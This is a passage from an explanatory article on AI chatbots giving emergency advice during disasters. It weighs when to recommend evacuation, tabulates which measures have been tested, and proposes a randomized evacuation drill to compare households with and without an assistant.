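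The rule has limits. People who evacuate needlessly can block the roads, as in Honolulu, so when there is time a chatbot should first suggest less disruptive precautions, such as packing, waking the family or moving to the edge of the danger zone. It also isn't always obvious which choice is more cautious. If smoke has covered the only road out, leaving may be more dangerous than staying. A chatbot that can't tell which is safer should give the official instruction and a number to call instead of guessing.

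### Which measures have been evaluated

Few of these measures have had any test, and none has had a published trial during a real disaster.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Giving a chatbot live alerts | One developer's replay of recorded weather alerts |
| Agencies' own chatbots | Journalists' tests in California and New York, and New York's audit |
| AI-written emergency messages | Reactions to Facebook advertisements in Austin |
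| Personal advice based on official alerts | Lim's simulations, small user study and city pilot |
| Alert agreements with AI companies | Proposed |
| A crisis mode that includes chatbots | Proposed |
| AIDE's six actions | Plans published in August 2026 |
| A lower bar for advising more precaution | Built into Climate RADAR, but not tested separately |
| AB 489, the EU AI Act and device rules | No published measure of their effect on emergency decisions |

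An evacuation drill would be a practical first test. A county could randomly give some households a standard alert and others the same alert plus an assistant that reports it. To recreate the Altadena failure on a small scale, the organizers could leave one street off the practice order while showing smoke nearby. They could then count how many people in each group checked the official map, left in time, or left when they should have stayed.
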